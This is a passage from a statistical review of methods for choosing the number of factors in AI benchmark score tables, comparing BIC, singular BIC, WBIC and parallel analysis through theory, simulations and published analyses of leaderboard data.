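
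A rough calculation gives the right value for the factor model. A necessary loading must lie within about 1/√n of its true value. A surplus loading can vary more, because it affects the correlations only through its products with other surplus loadings. If all the surplus loadings are smaller than about n^(−1/4), their products are smaller than about 1/√n, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 10,000 models, a necessary loading must be within about 0.01 of its true value, but a surplus loading can be anywhere up to about 0.1. Each surplus loading therefore adds only a quarter of log n to the penalty.

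Suppose the model has k factors and the truth has r. After rotation, there are k − r surplus factors with p − r free loadings each. The learning coefficient should then be half the parameter count of the r-factor model, plus (p − r)(k − r)/4. In November 2025, Drton and colleagues proved that this value is exact for a typical r-factor truth. They write it as

ℓ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)] / 4

and show that the multiplicity is 1, so the log log term vanishes. Their proof uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that changes coordinates until crossing sets like the ten segments take a simple standard form.

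If r = k, there are no surplus factors. The numerator is then p(k + 2) + k(p − k + 1) = 2(k + 1)p − k(k − 1), and a quarter of it is half the parameter count, (k + 1)p − k(k − 1)/2. BIC's penalty is therefore correct for a model with the true number of factors. It is too large for bigger models. For ten benchmarks, the coefficients are:

| Factors in the model | Truth has 0 | Truth has 1 | Truth has 2 | Truth has 3 | Half the parameter count |
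|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | | | | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 10 | | | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.25 | 14.5 | | 14.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Suppose one factor is enough and the analyst tries a second. BIC raises the coefficient of log n by 4.5, from 10 to 14.5, but the correct increase is 2.25, to 12.25. In general, if k − 1 factors are enough, adding a k-th should raise the coefficient by (p − k + 1)/4, half of BIC's (p − k + 1)/2. For further surplus factors, the correct increase is closer to BIC's. With one true factor, a third factor should add another 2.25, compared with 4 under BIC.

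### The singular BIC

These coefficients are hard to use because they depend on r, the true number of factors, which the analyst is trying to find. Estimating r first and plugging it in doesn't solve the problem, since the coefficient jumps as the true model changes, and near a jump the estimate could fall on either side.

Drton and Plummer's solution, the singular BIC (sBIC), averages over the possibilities. For a model with k factors and each possible truth r from 0 to k, one computes

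L(k, r) = maximum likelihood of the k-factor model × n^(−ℓ)

with the coefficient ℓ for that k and r. The approximate marginal likelihood of the k-factor model, L(k), is a weighted average of these values. The weight on each r should reflect how well the r-factor model explains the data, which is what its own marginal likelihood measures. This is circular, because the marginal likelihoods are the unknowns. Drton and Plummer therefore put the approximations on both sides of the equation:

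L(k) = [sum over r ≤ k of L(k, r) × L(r)] / [sum over r ≤ k of L(r)]

The analyst can then solve the equations one at a time, starting with the smallest model:

1. With no factors, r can only be 0, so L(0) = L(0, 0). The score is the same as under ordinary BIC.
2. With one factor, L(0) is known and L(1) appears on both sides. Multiplying out gives L(1)² + [L(0) − L(1, 1)] × L(1) − L(1, 0) × L(0) = 0, a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution.
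3. Each larger model gives an equation of the same kind, x² + bx − c = 0. Here b is the sum of L(r) over all smaller models minus L(k, k), and c is the sum of L(k, r) × L(r) over the smaller models. The solution is x = [−b + √(b² + 4c)] / 2.
4. The sBIC of each model is log L(k), and the analyst picks the k with the highest value.

This takes hardly any more computing than BIC, since both need the same maximum likelihoods.

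The average includes the smaller models as separate candidates to allow for the possibility that some of the k factors are surplus. An average over only the posterior distribution within the k-factor model would treat all k factors as real and give ordinary BIC again, because a smooth prior gives zero probability to loadings that are exactly zero.

Drton and Plummer present the system of equations as a heuristic rather than deriving it. But they prove that, as intended, the sBIC of any model that contains the true distribution differs from the model's log marginal likelihood only by a bounded amount for large n. The sBIC penalty is never larger than BIC's.

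A disadvantage is that a model's score depends on which smaller models are on the list. If an analyst leaves out the zero-factor model, the one-factor model becomes the smallest and gets its ordinary BIC score. This makes little difference if the omitted model fits badly. In the ten-benchmark example, the first factor raises the log-likelihood by 486 at n = 100, so leaving out the zero-factor model doesn't matter.

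### The ten benchmarks under BIC and sBIC

Suppose the observed correlations equal the true ones exactly, so that there is no sampling noise. For normally distributed scores, the log-likelihood is

−(n/2) [p log 2π + log det Σ + trace(Σ⁻¹S)]

where S is the observed correlation matrix and Σ is the fitted one. The trace term is 10 for both the one-factor and the two-factor fit, so only log det Σ differs. It is the sum of the logarithms of the fitted eigenvalues.

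The eigenvalues of the best one-factor model are 7.56 and nine times 0.271. Those of the two-factor model are 7.56, 0.76 and eight times 0.21. The second factor therefore raises the log-likelihood by

(n/2) [9 log 0.271 − log 0.76 − 8 log 0.21] = 0.506 n

The large eigenvalue of 7.56 is the same in both models and cancels when they are compared, so the general factor doesn't hide the second factor as it did in parallel analysis.

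Under BIC, the second factor has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 4.5 log n. The threshold under sBIC is found by setting L(2) equal to L(1) in the quadratic equation. If the zero-factor model is negligible, this gives L(2, 1) + L(2, 2) = 2 L(1), and the required gain is very nearly 2.25 log n + log 2.

| Number of AI models | Gain from the second factor | Gain needed under BIC | Gain needed under sBIC |
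|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.6 | 20.7 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 8.3 |

With 100 models, BIC and sBIC both select two factors, the correct number. A third factor would add nothing to the fit, so neither criterion selects it. With 30 models, BIC selects one factor by a narrow margin, while sBIC still selects two.

BIC and sBIC also differ in how strongly they favor one number of factors over another. Exponentiating the difference between two models' scores gives the approximate odds between them. At n = 30, BIC makes two factors slightly less likely than one, with odds of 0.89 to 1, while sBIC makes two factors 43 times as likely. At n = 100, the two criteria give almost exactly the same odds. At that sample size, the evidence against one factor is so strong that sBIC puts nearly all its weight on the possibility that there are truly two factors, and BIC's penalty is correct in that case.

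The lower threshold also makes it easier to accept a factor that isn't real. With real data, a third factor would fit some of the noise and raise the log-likelihood a little. To be accepted at n = 100, it would need a gain of 18.4 under BIC but only 9.9 under sBIC. Simulations could estimate how often noise alone is enough to reach either threshold.

Drton and Plummer also compared BIC and sBIC on real data, using 143 observations of changes in the exchange rates of six currencies against the pound. Hedibert Lopes and Mike West had already estimated the probability of each number of factors with a full Bayesian computation. They found 88% for two factors and 12% for three with one prior, and 98% and 2% with another. BIC gave two factors too high a probability, and sBIC came closer to the full Bayesian results. The same was true when Drton and Plummer drew smaller samples of 25 to 100 observations.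 This is only one data set and two priors, but the error is in the direction expected from the learning coefficients, since BIC penalises the three-factor model too heavily if two factors are enough.

### The case for ordinary BIC

Many analysts use BIC to choose the number of factors. In April 2026, Nguyen and Hirose proved that BIC is strongly consistent under stated conditions, which means that as n grows, the number of factors it chooses eventually becomes correct and stays correct. This holds despite the singularities because the proof works with covariance matrices instead of loadings, so it doesn't matter that many different loadings give the same matrix.

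A model with too few factors loses log-likelihood in proportion to n. In the example, the one-factor model loses 0.506 per AI model. A model with too many factors gains log-likelihood by fitting noise, but the gain is at most a multiple of log log n. BIC's penalty grows in proportion to log n, which is slower than the loss and faster than the gain. For large enough n, BIC therefore keeps every necessary factor and rejects surplus ones.

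Many penalties besides BIC's would also satisfy this argument. Nguyen and Hirose's theorem only requires that the penalty grow more slowly than n and that the extra penalty for surplus factors grow faster than log log n. A penalty half or ten times the size of BIC's would qualify. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) falls outside the theorem because its penalty is one point per parameter however large n is. Drton and Plummer proved that sBIC is consistent too, so consistency is no reason to choose between BIC and sBIC. They do differ at realistic values of n. In the noise-free example, BIC needs at least 31 models to find the second factor and sBIC needs 13, although correlations from 13 real models would be far too noisy to rely on.

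The two results also concern different goals. Nguyen and Hirose ask whether BIC selects the right number of factors given enough data. sBIC is meant to approximate the marginal likelihood, which can be used to measure how strongly the data favour one number over another. An analyst with thousands of AI models who wants a single number has little reason to give up BIC, but sBIC is better for one with a few dozen models who wants to know whether a second factor is plausible.

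Nguyen and Hirose's theorem also covers the case in which no model on the list is exactly true. The right number is then the smallest k that gives the best approximation to the true covariance matrix. This case requires two further conditions, which hold automatically when one of the models is true. All the models that achieve the best approximation must give the same covariance matrices, and the fit must get worse at least quadratically with distance from those matrices. If two models of different size fit equally well but with different matrices, chance differences in their log-likelihoods grow like √n and can exceed a penalty of order log n.

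For AI benchmarks, probably none of the candidate factor models is exactly true. Benchmarks can share a prompt format, a source of questions or a scoring method, and each could create a small extra correlation. If every additional factor improves the approximation a little, the best k is the largest one the analyst considers, and BIC will select it given enough AI models.

In the ten-benchmark example, if the correlation within groups stays at 0.79, BIC selects two factors from 100 models only when the correlation between groups is lower by at least about 0.06. With 4,395 models, the number in Kearns's table, a gap of about 0.009 is enough, so BIC would report two factors even if the correlation between groups were 0.78. The second factor would be real, but few people would call it a separate ability. A large k from a table with thousands of rows can therefore reflect the number of rows as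 much as the variety of the models' abilities.

### WBIC

sBIC depends on someone having worked out the learning coefficients. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) does without them. It uses a flattened version of the posterior distribution, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 this is just the prior, and at β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. Watanabe proved that there is exactly one β at which the average log-likelihood over the flattened distribution equals the log marginal likelihood. For large n, that β is close to 1/log n.

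The analyst therefore sets β to 1/log n, which is 0.22 for 100 models, draws many parameter values from the flattened posterior, and averages their log-likelihoods. This average is lower than the best achievable log-likelihood by about λ/β, which equals λ log n for this β. The average therefore includes the right penalty, and the analyst doesn't need to know λ. In a regular model, WBIC agrees with BIC for large n.

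*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) presents WBIC's main advantage as needing samples at only one value of β, whereas other ways of estimating a marginal likelihood take a lot of computation. WBIC still takes more computation than sBIC, which needs only the maximum likelihoods. WBIC also requires an explicit prior for every loading and unique variance, while sBIC depends on the prior only through the learning coefficients.

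WBIC is also a less precise approximation than sBIC. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), WBIC can differ from the log marginal likelihood by a random amount of order √(log n), which grows slowly with n, whereas the error of sBIC stays bounded. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) shows that WBIC also tends to be too high and proposes a correction. In a test with two regression models for the strength of 42 pieces of pine, the exact log marginal likelihoods were −310.1 and −301.7. WBIC gave −308.1 and −299.3, and the corrected version gave −310.1 and −300.8.

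The correction brought both scores closer to their exact values but made the difference between them less accurate, and only the difference matters for choosing between models. The exact difference was 8.4. WBIC gave 8.8 without the correction and 9.3 with it. The uncorrected difference was closer because the errors in the two scores were nearly equal and mostly cancelled. We can't tell from one data set whether this is typical, but it is a reason not to judge a criterion only by how accurately it scores each model.

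For a standard factor analysis of benchmark scores, the formula of Drton and colleagues makes WBIC largely unnecessary. WBIC could still be useful for variants whose coefficients nobody has worked out, such as models that force certain loadings to be zero.

### Learning coefficients of neural networks

Researchers also estimate learning coefficients for neural networks, including the language models whose scores appear in these tables. The theory is the same, but it is applied to different parameters and data. In a factor analysis, the parameters are loadings and unique variances, n is the number of AI models, and the coefficient measures the complexity of a statistical description of their scores. For a neural network, the parameters are the network's weights, and n is the number of examples used to measure its prediction error.

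The neural-network version is also local, meaning it describes the region around one setting of the weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates it for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The method samples weights near a given setting, using a penalty to keep them close, and measures how much worse the network predicts the next piece of text on average. If the error rises only a little, many nearby settings work about equally well and the coefficient is low. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes this number as a measure of a network's effective complexity.

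Such values are usually estimates, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the usual sampling method has no theoretical guarantee of converging. The coefficients in sBIC for factor analysis instead come from an exact formula that depends only on p, k and r. They would be the same if the ten columns held schoolchildren's exam results instead of benchmark scores, so a low coefficient for a factor model is not evidence about how simple the AI models are inside.

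### What the results assume

Like parallel analysis, all of these results assume that the rows of the score matrix are independent draws. If 100 related models carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the gain of 51 in the example should be about 15, and BIC selects one factor instead of two.

The theory also assumes that p stays fixed while n grows. A table with 4,395 models and 19 tasks fits that assumption well, but Burnell and colleagues' table, with 29 models and 27 tasks, does not. A three-factor model of 27 tasks has 105 free parameters, and 29 AI models are far too few to estimate each one as precisely as the derivation assumes.

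Even with few benchmarks, a small n is a problem because BIC and sBIC both leave out a remainder that depends on the prior and stays bounded as n grows, but doesn't shrink to zero. At n = 30, a remainder of a few points could cancel the two-factor model's 3.8-point lead under sBIC. At n = 100, the lead is about 30 points, so a remainder of that size would not cancel it.

The likelihood in sBIC assumes normally distributed scores. Nguyen and Hirose's theorem requires only independent rows with finite fourth moments, and benchmark scores always have finite fourth moments because they lie between fixed limits. But the theorem doesn't cover tables with missing cells, and many tables of AI scores have them.

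sBIC also requires the true matrix to be generic, meaning that it isn't one of a few special matrices where the learning coefficient is even smaller. Drton and colleagues worked out these exceptions for the one-factor model. With ten benchmarks, the coefficient is 10 if at least three benchmarks load on the factor, 9.5 if exactly two do, and 7.5 if at most one does. They also showed that when the true matrix has one factor, the general formula holds for larger models as long as no two benchmarks have a correlation of exactly zero. Tables of AI scores should meet this condition, since nearly all their correlations are clearly positive. For true matrices with two or more factors, they proved that the formula holds in almost every case but didn't list the exceptions.

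## Tests of the methods on data with a known number of factors

The theory behind BIC and sBIC applies when n is large, but many tables of AI scores are small. Nobody knows the true number of factors behind a real table, so researchers test the rules on simulated data. They pick a model with, say, three factors, draw many data sets from it, and record how often each rule gives three.

### BIC against sBIC

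Drton and Plummer tested sBIC on reduced-rank regression, which is singular in much the same way as factor analysis. The model predicts several outcomes from a limited number of weighted sums of the inputs. That number is the rank of the matrix of regression coefficients, and it corresponds to the number of factors in factor analysis. They simulated data with 10 outcomes, 15 inputs and a true rank of 5, running 200 simulations at each sample size. The singular values, which measure the strength of the five dimensions, ranged from 1.2 down to 0.4.

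With 300 observations, sBIC found the correct rank, 5, in the vast majority of runs, while BIC chose 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, BIC and sBIC were each wrong only twice, with BIC choosing rank 4 both times and sBIC choosing rank 6. WBIC's answers varied more, but Drton and Plummer used default priors and think better ones would improve it.

In their exchange-rate example, sBIC came closer than BIC to the full Bayesian computation. The true number of factors behind the six currencies is unknown, so the example can show how well a criterion approximates the Bayesian answer, but not whether that answer is right.

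*Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (Drton, McCormack and Windisch, August 2026) contains a larger set of simulations. It also derives the learning coefficients for a version of the factor model in which every column has the same unique variance. An extra component in this version raises the coefficient by exactly as much as an extra factor does in ordinary factor analysis, so the results should be a fair guide to both models.

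The table shows how often BIC and sBIC found the right number of components in data with 20 columns, with 1,000 data sets drawn for each setting. The three "strong" components each have an eigenvalue five times that of the noise. The three "graded" components have eigenvalues four, three and two times that of the noise.

| Rows | No components: BIC | No components: sBIC | Three strong: BIC | Three strong: sBIC | Three graded: BIC | Three graded: sBIC |
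|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 81% | 24% | 76% | 0% | 20% |
| 50 | 100% | 94% | 67% | 93% | 0% | 19% |
| 250 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 26% | 96% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Because of its lower threshold, sBIC sometimes found components in pure noise (the columns with no components). It found at least one in 19% of the runs with 30 rows and in 6% of the runs with 50 rows, while BIC almost never did. But BIC missed real components far more often than sBIC found false ones. With 30 rows and three strong components, BIC found the right number in only 24% of the runs. With 50 rows and three graded components, both criteria did badly, but sBIC was off by 1.0 components on average and BIC by 2.4.

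Drton and colleagues also tested an approximate form of cross-validation, which scores each number of components by how well it predicts entries hidden from the method. With 50 rows and ten strong components, it found the right number in 62% of runs, compared with 26% for sBIC and none for BIC. But with graded components, it was right in at most 12% of runs whenever there was at least one component to find, even with 4,000 rows. This is probably because including a weak but real component can make predictions worse when the method estimates each row's value on it with too much error. The best number for prediction can therefore be smaller than the true number.

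On small real data sets, BIC and sBIC can disagree widely. For 24 decathletes' scores in ten events, BIC chose one component and sBIC chose a model with four factors. For 21 wines rated on 14 qualities, BIC chose four components and sBIC chose eight. The true numbers are unknown. Many AI score tables are also small, with only slightly more rows than these.

### Parallel analysis when factors are correlated

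Most simulations of parallel analysis come from psychology. Auerswald (2017), in *Generating Non-normal Distributions*, used simulated data to compare several rules for choosing the number of factors. Parallel analysis was the most accurate, and the shape of the distribution did not affect its accuracy. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* also found that parallel analysis came close to the true number of factors, four, with 200 simulated people, whether their abilities were normally distributed or strongly skewed.

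In the 2019 version of the comparison, Auerswald and Morten Moshagen concluded that no rule was best under all conditions. They recommended combining parallel analysis with a newer method, such as the empirical Kaiser criterion or Ruscio and Roche's comparison data method.

A high correlation between factors is the condition that matters most for AI scores. In *Exploratory graph analysis*, Golino and Epskamp (2017) varied this correlation in 32,000 simulated data sets of yes-or-no test items. Each data set had two or four factors, five or ten items per factor, and 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people, and the factors correlated at 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. They applied seven methods to every data set, including parallel analysis, BIC, the minimum average partial test, the Kaiser rule and their own new method.

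Exploratory graph analysis estimates the number of factors by counting clusters in a network of items, rather than by applying an eigenvalue cut-off. It computes the partial correlation between each pair of items, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other items. It then shrinks the small partial correlations to zero and treats the rest as links in the network.

With two factors, several of the methods did about equally well. With four factors that correlated at 0.7, only exploratory graph analysis could find the right number, and with 5,000 people it did so every time. Most AI score tables have far fewer than 5,000 rows.

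In the ten invented benchmarks, partial correlations separate the two groups more clearly than ordinary correlations do. The ordinary correlations are similar, 0.79 within groups and 0.68 between them, because the general factor raises both. The partial correlations are 0.20 within groups and 0.03 between them. With 100 models, however, each partial correlation would have a sampling error of about 0.1, which would make the groups harder to distinguish.

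Golino and Epskamp also review earlier simulations. Parallel analysis and the minimum average partial test worked well when the sample had at least 500 people, the factors were weakly or moderately correlated, and the loadings were fairly high. Both methods underestimated the number of factors when the factors were highly correlated, the sample was small or each factor had few items. The Kaiser rule overestimated the number in about 90% of the 10,000 data sets that Ruscio and Roche simulated.

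The evidence on BIC conflicts. Preacher and colleagues found that it worked well in small samples but chose too many factors in large ones. Dziak and colleagues found that it chose too few factors in small samples and improved above 200 people. Differences in the simulated data might explain the conflict, since BIC keeps adding minor factors as the sample grows only if no candidate model is exactly true.

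None of these simulations compares sBIC with parallel analysis. The psychological studies leave out sBIC, and Drton and colleagues cite parallel analysis but don't test it. No simulation imitates a typical table of AI scores either, with a few dozen related models, one dominant factor and many empty cells. It is therefore unclear which method would do better on such a table, although theory gives some indication.

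### The smallest factor a table can reveal

Random matrix theory gives a limit on how weak a factor can be before it disappears from the leading eigenvalues. If all benchmarks have the same unique variance, a factor's strength, s, is the variance it adds along its own component divided by that unique variance.

In units of the unique variance, noise alone produces eigenvalues up to about (1 + √(p/n))². The factor's true eigenvalue is 1 + s, and in a large table chance raises the observed one to about

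(1 + s)(1 + p/(ns))

A factor shows up in the eigenvalues only if its strength, s, is greater than √(p/n). If s = √(p/n), the factor's eigenvalue equals (1 + √(p/n))², the largest noise eigenvalue. If the factor is weaker, its eigenvalue doesn't separate from the noise, and the leading eigenvalues look much as they would without it.

For 10 benchmarks and 100 models, the limit is √0.1 = 0.32. The second factor in the running example adds 0.55 to a unique variance of 0.21, so its strength is 2.6, about eight times the limit. The scores therefore contain more than enough information to find it, and parallel analysis misses it only because of shadowing.

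The table below shows how strong the second factor would have to be for each rule to find it. The calculation holds the correlation within groups at 0.79 and lowers the correlation between groups until the rule finds the factor. It assumes 100 models and, except for the detection limit, no sampling error in the real correlations.

| Limit or rule | Strength needed | Gap between the two correlations |
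|---|---|---|
| Detection limit | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| sBIC | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| BIC | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Parallel analysis | 5.6 | 0.23 |

The actual gap is 0.11, so BIC and sBIC find the factor and parallel analysis doesn't. On a table like this one, sBIC should detect a second factor about one sixth as strong as the weakest one parallel analysis can detect. The calculation doesn't show how often either rule would detect a factor that isn't real, but the simulations with 30 and 50 rows suggest that this risk is considerable for sBIC in small tables.

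With 40 benchmarks and 40 models, the detection limit rises to 1, so a factor must add at least as much variance as the unique variance of one benchmark to be detected. This table is still slightly better for detecting a broad factor than the one with 10 benchmarks and 100 models. If the 40 benchmarks form two groups of 20 with the same correlations as before, the second factor has a strength of 10.5 instead of 2.6. The smallest detectable gap is 0.42/√(np), so it depends on the total number of scores, np, which is 1,600 instead of 1,000.

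A narrow factor doesn't benefit in this way. If it affects only three benchmarks, adding 37 that don't depend on it raises the limit but leaves the factor's strength unchanged. An analyst looking for a narrow factor would therefore do better to add benchmarks that measure it, or to test more models.

The limit varies a lot between published tables. It is 0.96 for a table the size of Burnell and colleagues' (29 models and 27 tasks) and 0.07 for one the size of Kearns's (4,395 models and 19 tasks). These values are rough, because the theory assumes independent rows, equal unique variances and large tables. The theory also covers only what can be detected from the eigenvalues. Someone who already suspects that a particular pair of benchmarks shares something can test that pair directly.

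Drton and colleagues also proved how BIC and sBIC behave when p and n grow together, with p/n approaching a constant c below 1. BIC finds the right number of components if the weakest has a strength above c log n, and fails if it is below. The threshold for sBIC is half as high, (c/2) log n. Both thresholds rise with n, whereas the detection limit stays at √c, so in very large tables of this kind both criteria miss components that are clearly visible in the eigenvalues. AIC can find weaker components in these tables, but it is not consistent when p is fixed.

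The two formulas are inaccurate for small tables. For 10 benchmarks and 100 models, they give 0.46 for BIC and 0.23 for sBIC, far below the 1.4 and 0.9 in the table above. The sBIC value is even below the detection limit. The formulas keep only the term that dominates when the threshold strength is very large, and the terms they omit matter at this size.

### Choosing k when scores are missing

So far, every table has been complete. If some scores are missing, analysts can still fit a factor model by maximum likelihood, using the scores each AI model has, but the right n for BIC's penalty is less clear. A table may list 100 models, but if only 30 of them have a score on some benchmark, that benchmark's loadings are estimated from 30 scores.

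*Choosing the number of factors in factor analysis with incomplete data* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a hierarchical BIC (HBIC) that accounts for missing scores. Ordinary BIC applies a penalty of half of log n for every parameter, where n is the total number of models. For each parameter that belongs to benchmark i, HBIC uses half of log nᵢ instead, where nᵢ is the number of models with a score on that benchmark. If the table is complete, the two criteria are the same.

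Suppose five of the ten invented benchmarks have scores for all 100 models and the other five have scores for only 30. A second factor adds ten loadings, but only nine are free because rotation makes one redundant. HBIC drops the redundant loading from a benchmark with 30 scores, so the penalty is half of log 30 for each of four loadings and half of log 100 for each of the other five. The second factor has to raise the log-likelihood by 18.3 under HBIC, compared with 20.7 under BIC.

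Zhao and colleagues tested HBIC on simulated data sets of two sizes. The smaller had 250 rows, ten variables and three factors, and the larger had 400 rows, 40 variables and six factors. They deleted entries at random, but more from some variables than from others. In the hardest setting, half of the variables lost 10% of their entries and the rest lost 63% or more. The table shows for how many of 100 data sets each criterion gave the correct number of factors.

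| Table | Entries missing | AIC | BIC | HBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, 3 factors | 5% | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| | 36% | 82 | 96 | 98 |
| | 40% | 82 | 71 | 81 |
| 40 variables, 6 factors | 5% | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| | 36% | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| | 40% | 56 | 67 | 89 |

All of the errors by BIC and HBIC were undercounts, and all of AIC's were overcounts. HBIC was at least as accurate as BIC in every setting, and its advantage was largest when the most entries were missing. Accuracy fell quickly as more entries went missing. On the smaller table, the number of correct BIC estimates fell from 96 to 71 when the share of missing entries rose from 36% to 40%, which left some variables with only about 66 scores.

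HBIC corrects BIC for missing scores, whereas sBIC corrects it for singularity. HBIC adjusts the sample size in the penalty but still counts every parameter in full, so it penalizes surplus factors too heavily, as BIC does. In the ten-benchmark example, HBIC's correction lowers the threshold by 2.4 points, while sBIC's lowers it by 9.6 points in a complete table.

HBIC also assumes that scores are missing at random, meaning that, given the observed scores, the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on its value. Developers violate this assumption when they leave their worst results out of a report. The fitted correlations can then be wrong, and changing HBIC's penalty can't correct them.

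## Exploratory factor analyses of published benchmark scores

The rules for choosing the number of factors disagree most when a table has few models, few benchmarks and one dominant factor, as most published tables of AI scores do. At least six studies have used exploratory factor analysis on such tables, which means they looked for factors without specifying beforehand which benchmarks belong together. They found between one and eight factors.

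### Early studies

Burnell and colleagues took their scores from HELM, Stanford University's public collection of language-model tests. They kept 27 of its 34 tasks, dropping those with many missing scores, those with no clear cognitive basis, and one that nearly duplicated another. The 29 models came out between 2020 and early 2023, and the largest was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest.

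A scree plot suggested three or four factors. The Hull method gave three. It compares the improvement in fit from each extra factor with the number of parameters it adds, and stops where the improvement levels off. Three was also the most probable number in a Bayesian factor analysis that treated the number of factors as unknown. The three factors, named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, account for 82% of the variance and correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51.

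The model fits badly. Its comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should normally be at least 0.95, was 0.70. Its root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit that should be at most about 0.08, was 0.26. Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small sample, which is reasonable, since 29 models are too few to estimate the correlations among 27 tasks precisely. But the small sample also makes the estimate of three factors uncertain. The Bayesian analysis is only a partial check, because it uses the same 29 models. It also assigns each task to at most one factor, so it could not have found a general factor alongside narrower ones.

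Two of the three factors also depend on very few models. On the reasoning factor, the two largest InstructGPT models (early OpenAI models trained to follow instructions) score 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average, and no other model is much above 1. The published factor scores imply that these two models account for 78% of the variance on that factor. On the language modelling factor, the smallest InstructGPT model is 4 standard deviations below average and accounts for 56% of the variance. Models that are extreme on two tasks raise the correlation between them, which may be why BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates at 0.97 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

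A year later, Ilić and Gignac studied many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Many entries there are slightly altered copies of others, so they clustered similar entries and compared model names, which left 591 models. Looser filters that left 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results. The 12 tests were GSM8K, two tests of everyday reasoning called HellaSwag and Winogrande, and nine scores compiled from the subject exams in MMLU.

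All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. Parallel analysis gave one factor, but Ilić and Gignac found that one factor could not reproduce the correlations. The Tucker–Lewis index, another measure of fit that should be at least 0.95, was 0.81 with one factor and 0.87 with two. In the two-factor solution, HellaSwag had a loading of 1.07, which they took as a sign that the solution was unstable.

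Ilić and Gignac's final model has a general factor behind all 12 tests and a second factor behind the six tests of knowledge and reading. It also allows three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explain, such as the exams in European and US history, whose scores correlate at 0.97. The general factor accounts for 66% of the variance. Loadings on the second factor average 0.50, so it typically accounts for about a quarter of the variance in its six tests. The model fits well, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.98. But Ilić and Gignac added terms where earlier versions fitted badly, so the fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a model specified in advance.

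People often cite this study as finding a single general factor, but other counts are just as defensible. In the basic factor model, the parts of the scores that the factors don't explain can't correlate, so each of the three pairs where they do would need a small factor of its own. Counted that way, the final model has five factors.

### One factor in Danish, two elsewhere

In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) asked whether models that do well on one task in Danish also do well on others. They tested 83 models on eight tasks, including answering questions from the Danish citizenship test, summarizing local news and judging the sentiment of tweets. Parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule both gave one factor.

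They report that this factor explains 95% of the variance, but that figure isn't comparable with the percentages from other studies. It matches the first eigenvalue of their factor model (5.9) divided by the sum of the first two (5.9 + 0.3), which leaves out unique variance. Eight standardised scores have a total variance of 8, so the factor explains about 74% of it, close to the 75% that Holm and colleagues give for the first principal component.

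They also applied both rules to four tables from other leaderboards: ScandEval, which tests models in Scandinavian and other languages; HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Models | Benchmarks | Factors by the Kaiser rule | Factors by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm and colleagues' own | 83 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
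| ScandEval, full | 199 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Using parallel analysis, Holm and colleagues found two factors in every table except their own. In two of the tables, parallel analysis gave more factors than the Kaiser rule, which shouldn't happen if both rules use the same eigenvalues. The second eigenvalue of random data is normally above 1, so any component that exceeds it should pass the Kaiser rule too. They probably used different eigenvalues for the two rules, perhaps removing the unique variance for one of them.

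If they ran parallel analysis on the reduced correlation matrix, the difference in the number of models could explain why the two Danish tables differ. With eight tasks, the second eigenvalue from random data is about 0.4 for 83 models and about 0.25 for 199. A second factor with an eigenvalue of 0.3, the value in their own table, would therefore be rejected with 83 models but retained with 199. The tasks also differ, so this is only a possible explanation. Either way, the result for their own eight tasks is weak evidence that a single factor lies behind performance in Danish.

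### One factor behind ten current benchmarks

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzes the scores of 156 models on ten newer benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, programming, long documents, instruction following and tool use. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance. Its loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

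This is almost the same situation as the ten invented benchmarks, where parallel analysis missed a real factor. The first component accounts for at least 7.5 of the total variance of 10, leaving at most 2.5. In a random table of this shape, the second eigenvalue is about 1.3, so ordinary parallel analysis would have accepted a second component only if it accounted for more than half of the remaining variance. On the reduced correlation matrix, the threshold would have been lower, at about 0.4. The paper doesn't specify which version was used, and it gives no fit statistics that could show whether one factor was enough.

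The same paper has some evidence that the ten benchmarks don't cover every way in which models differ. It introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark based on three psychological tests, and applies it to ten models. One of the tests is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, among the six models with scores on both. Six models are far too few to establish a factor, but a table of scores that included several tests of this kind could well have needed a second factor.

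### Epoch AI's second component

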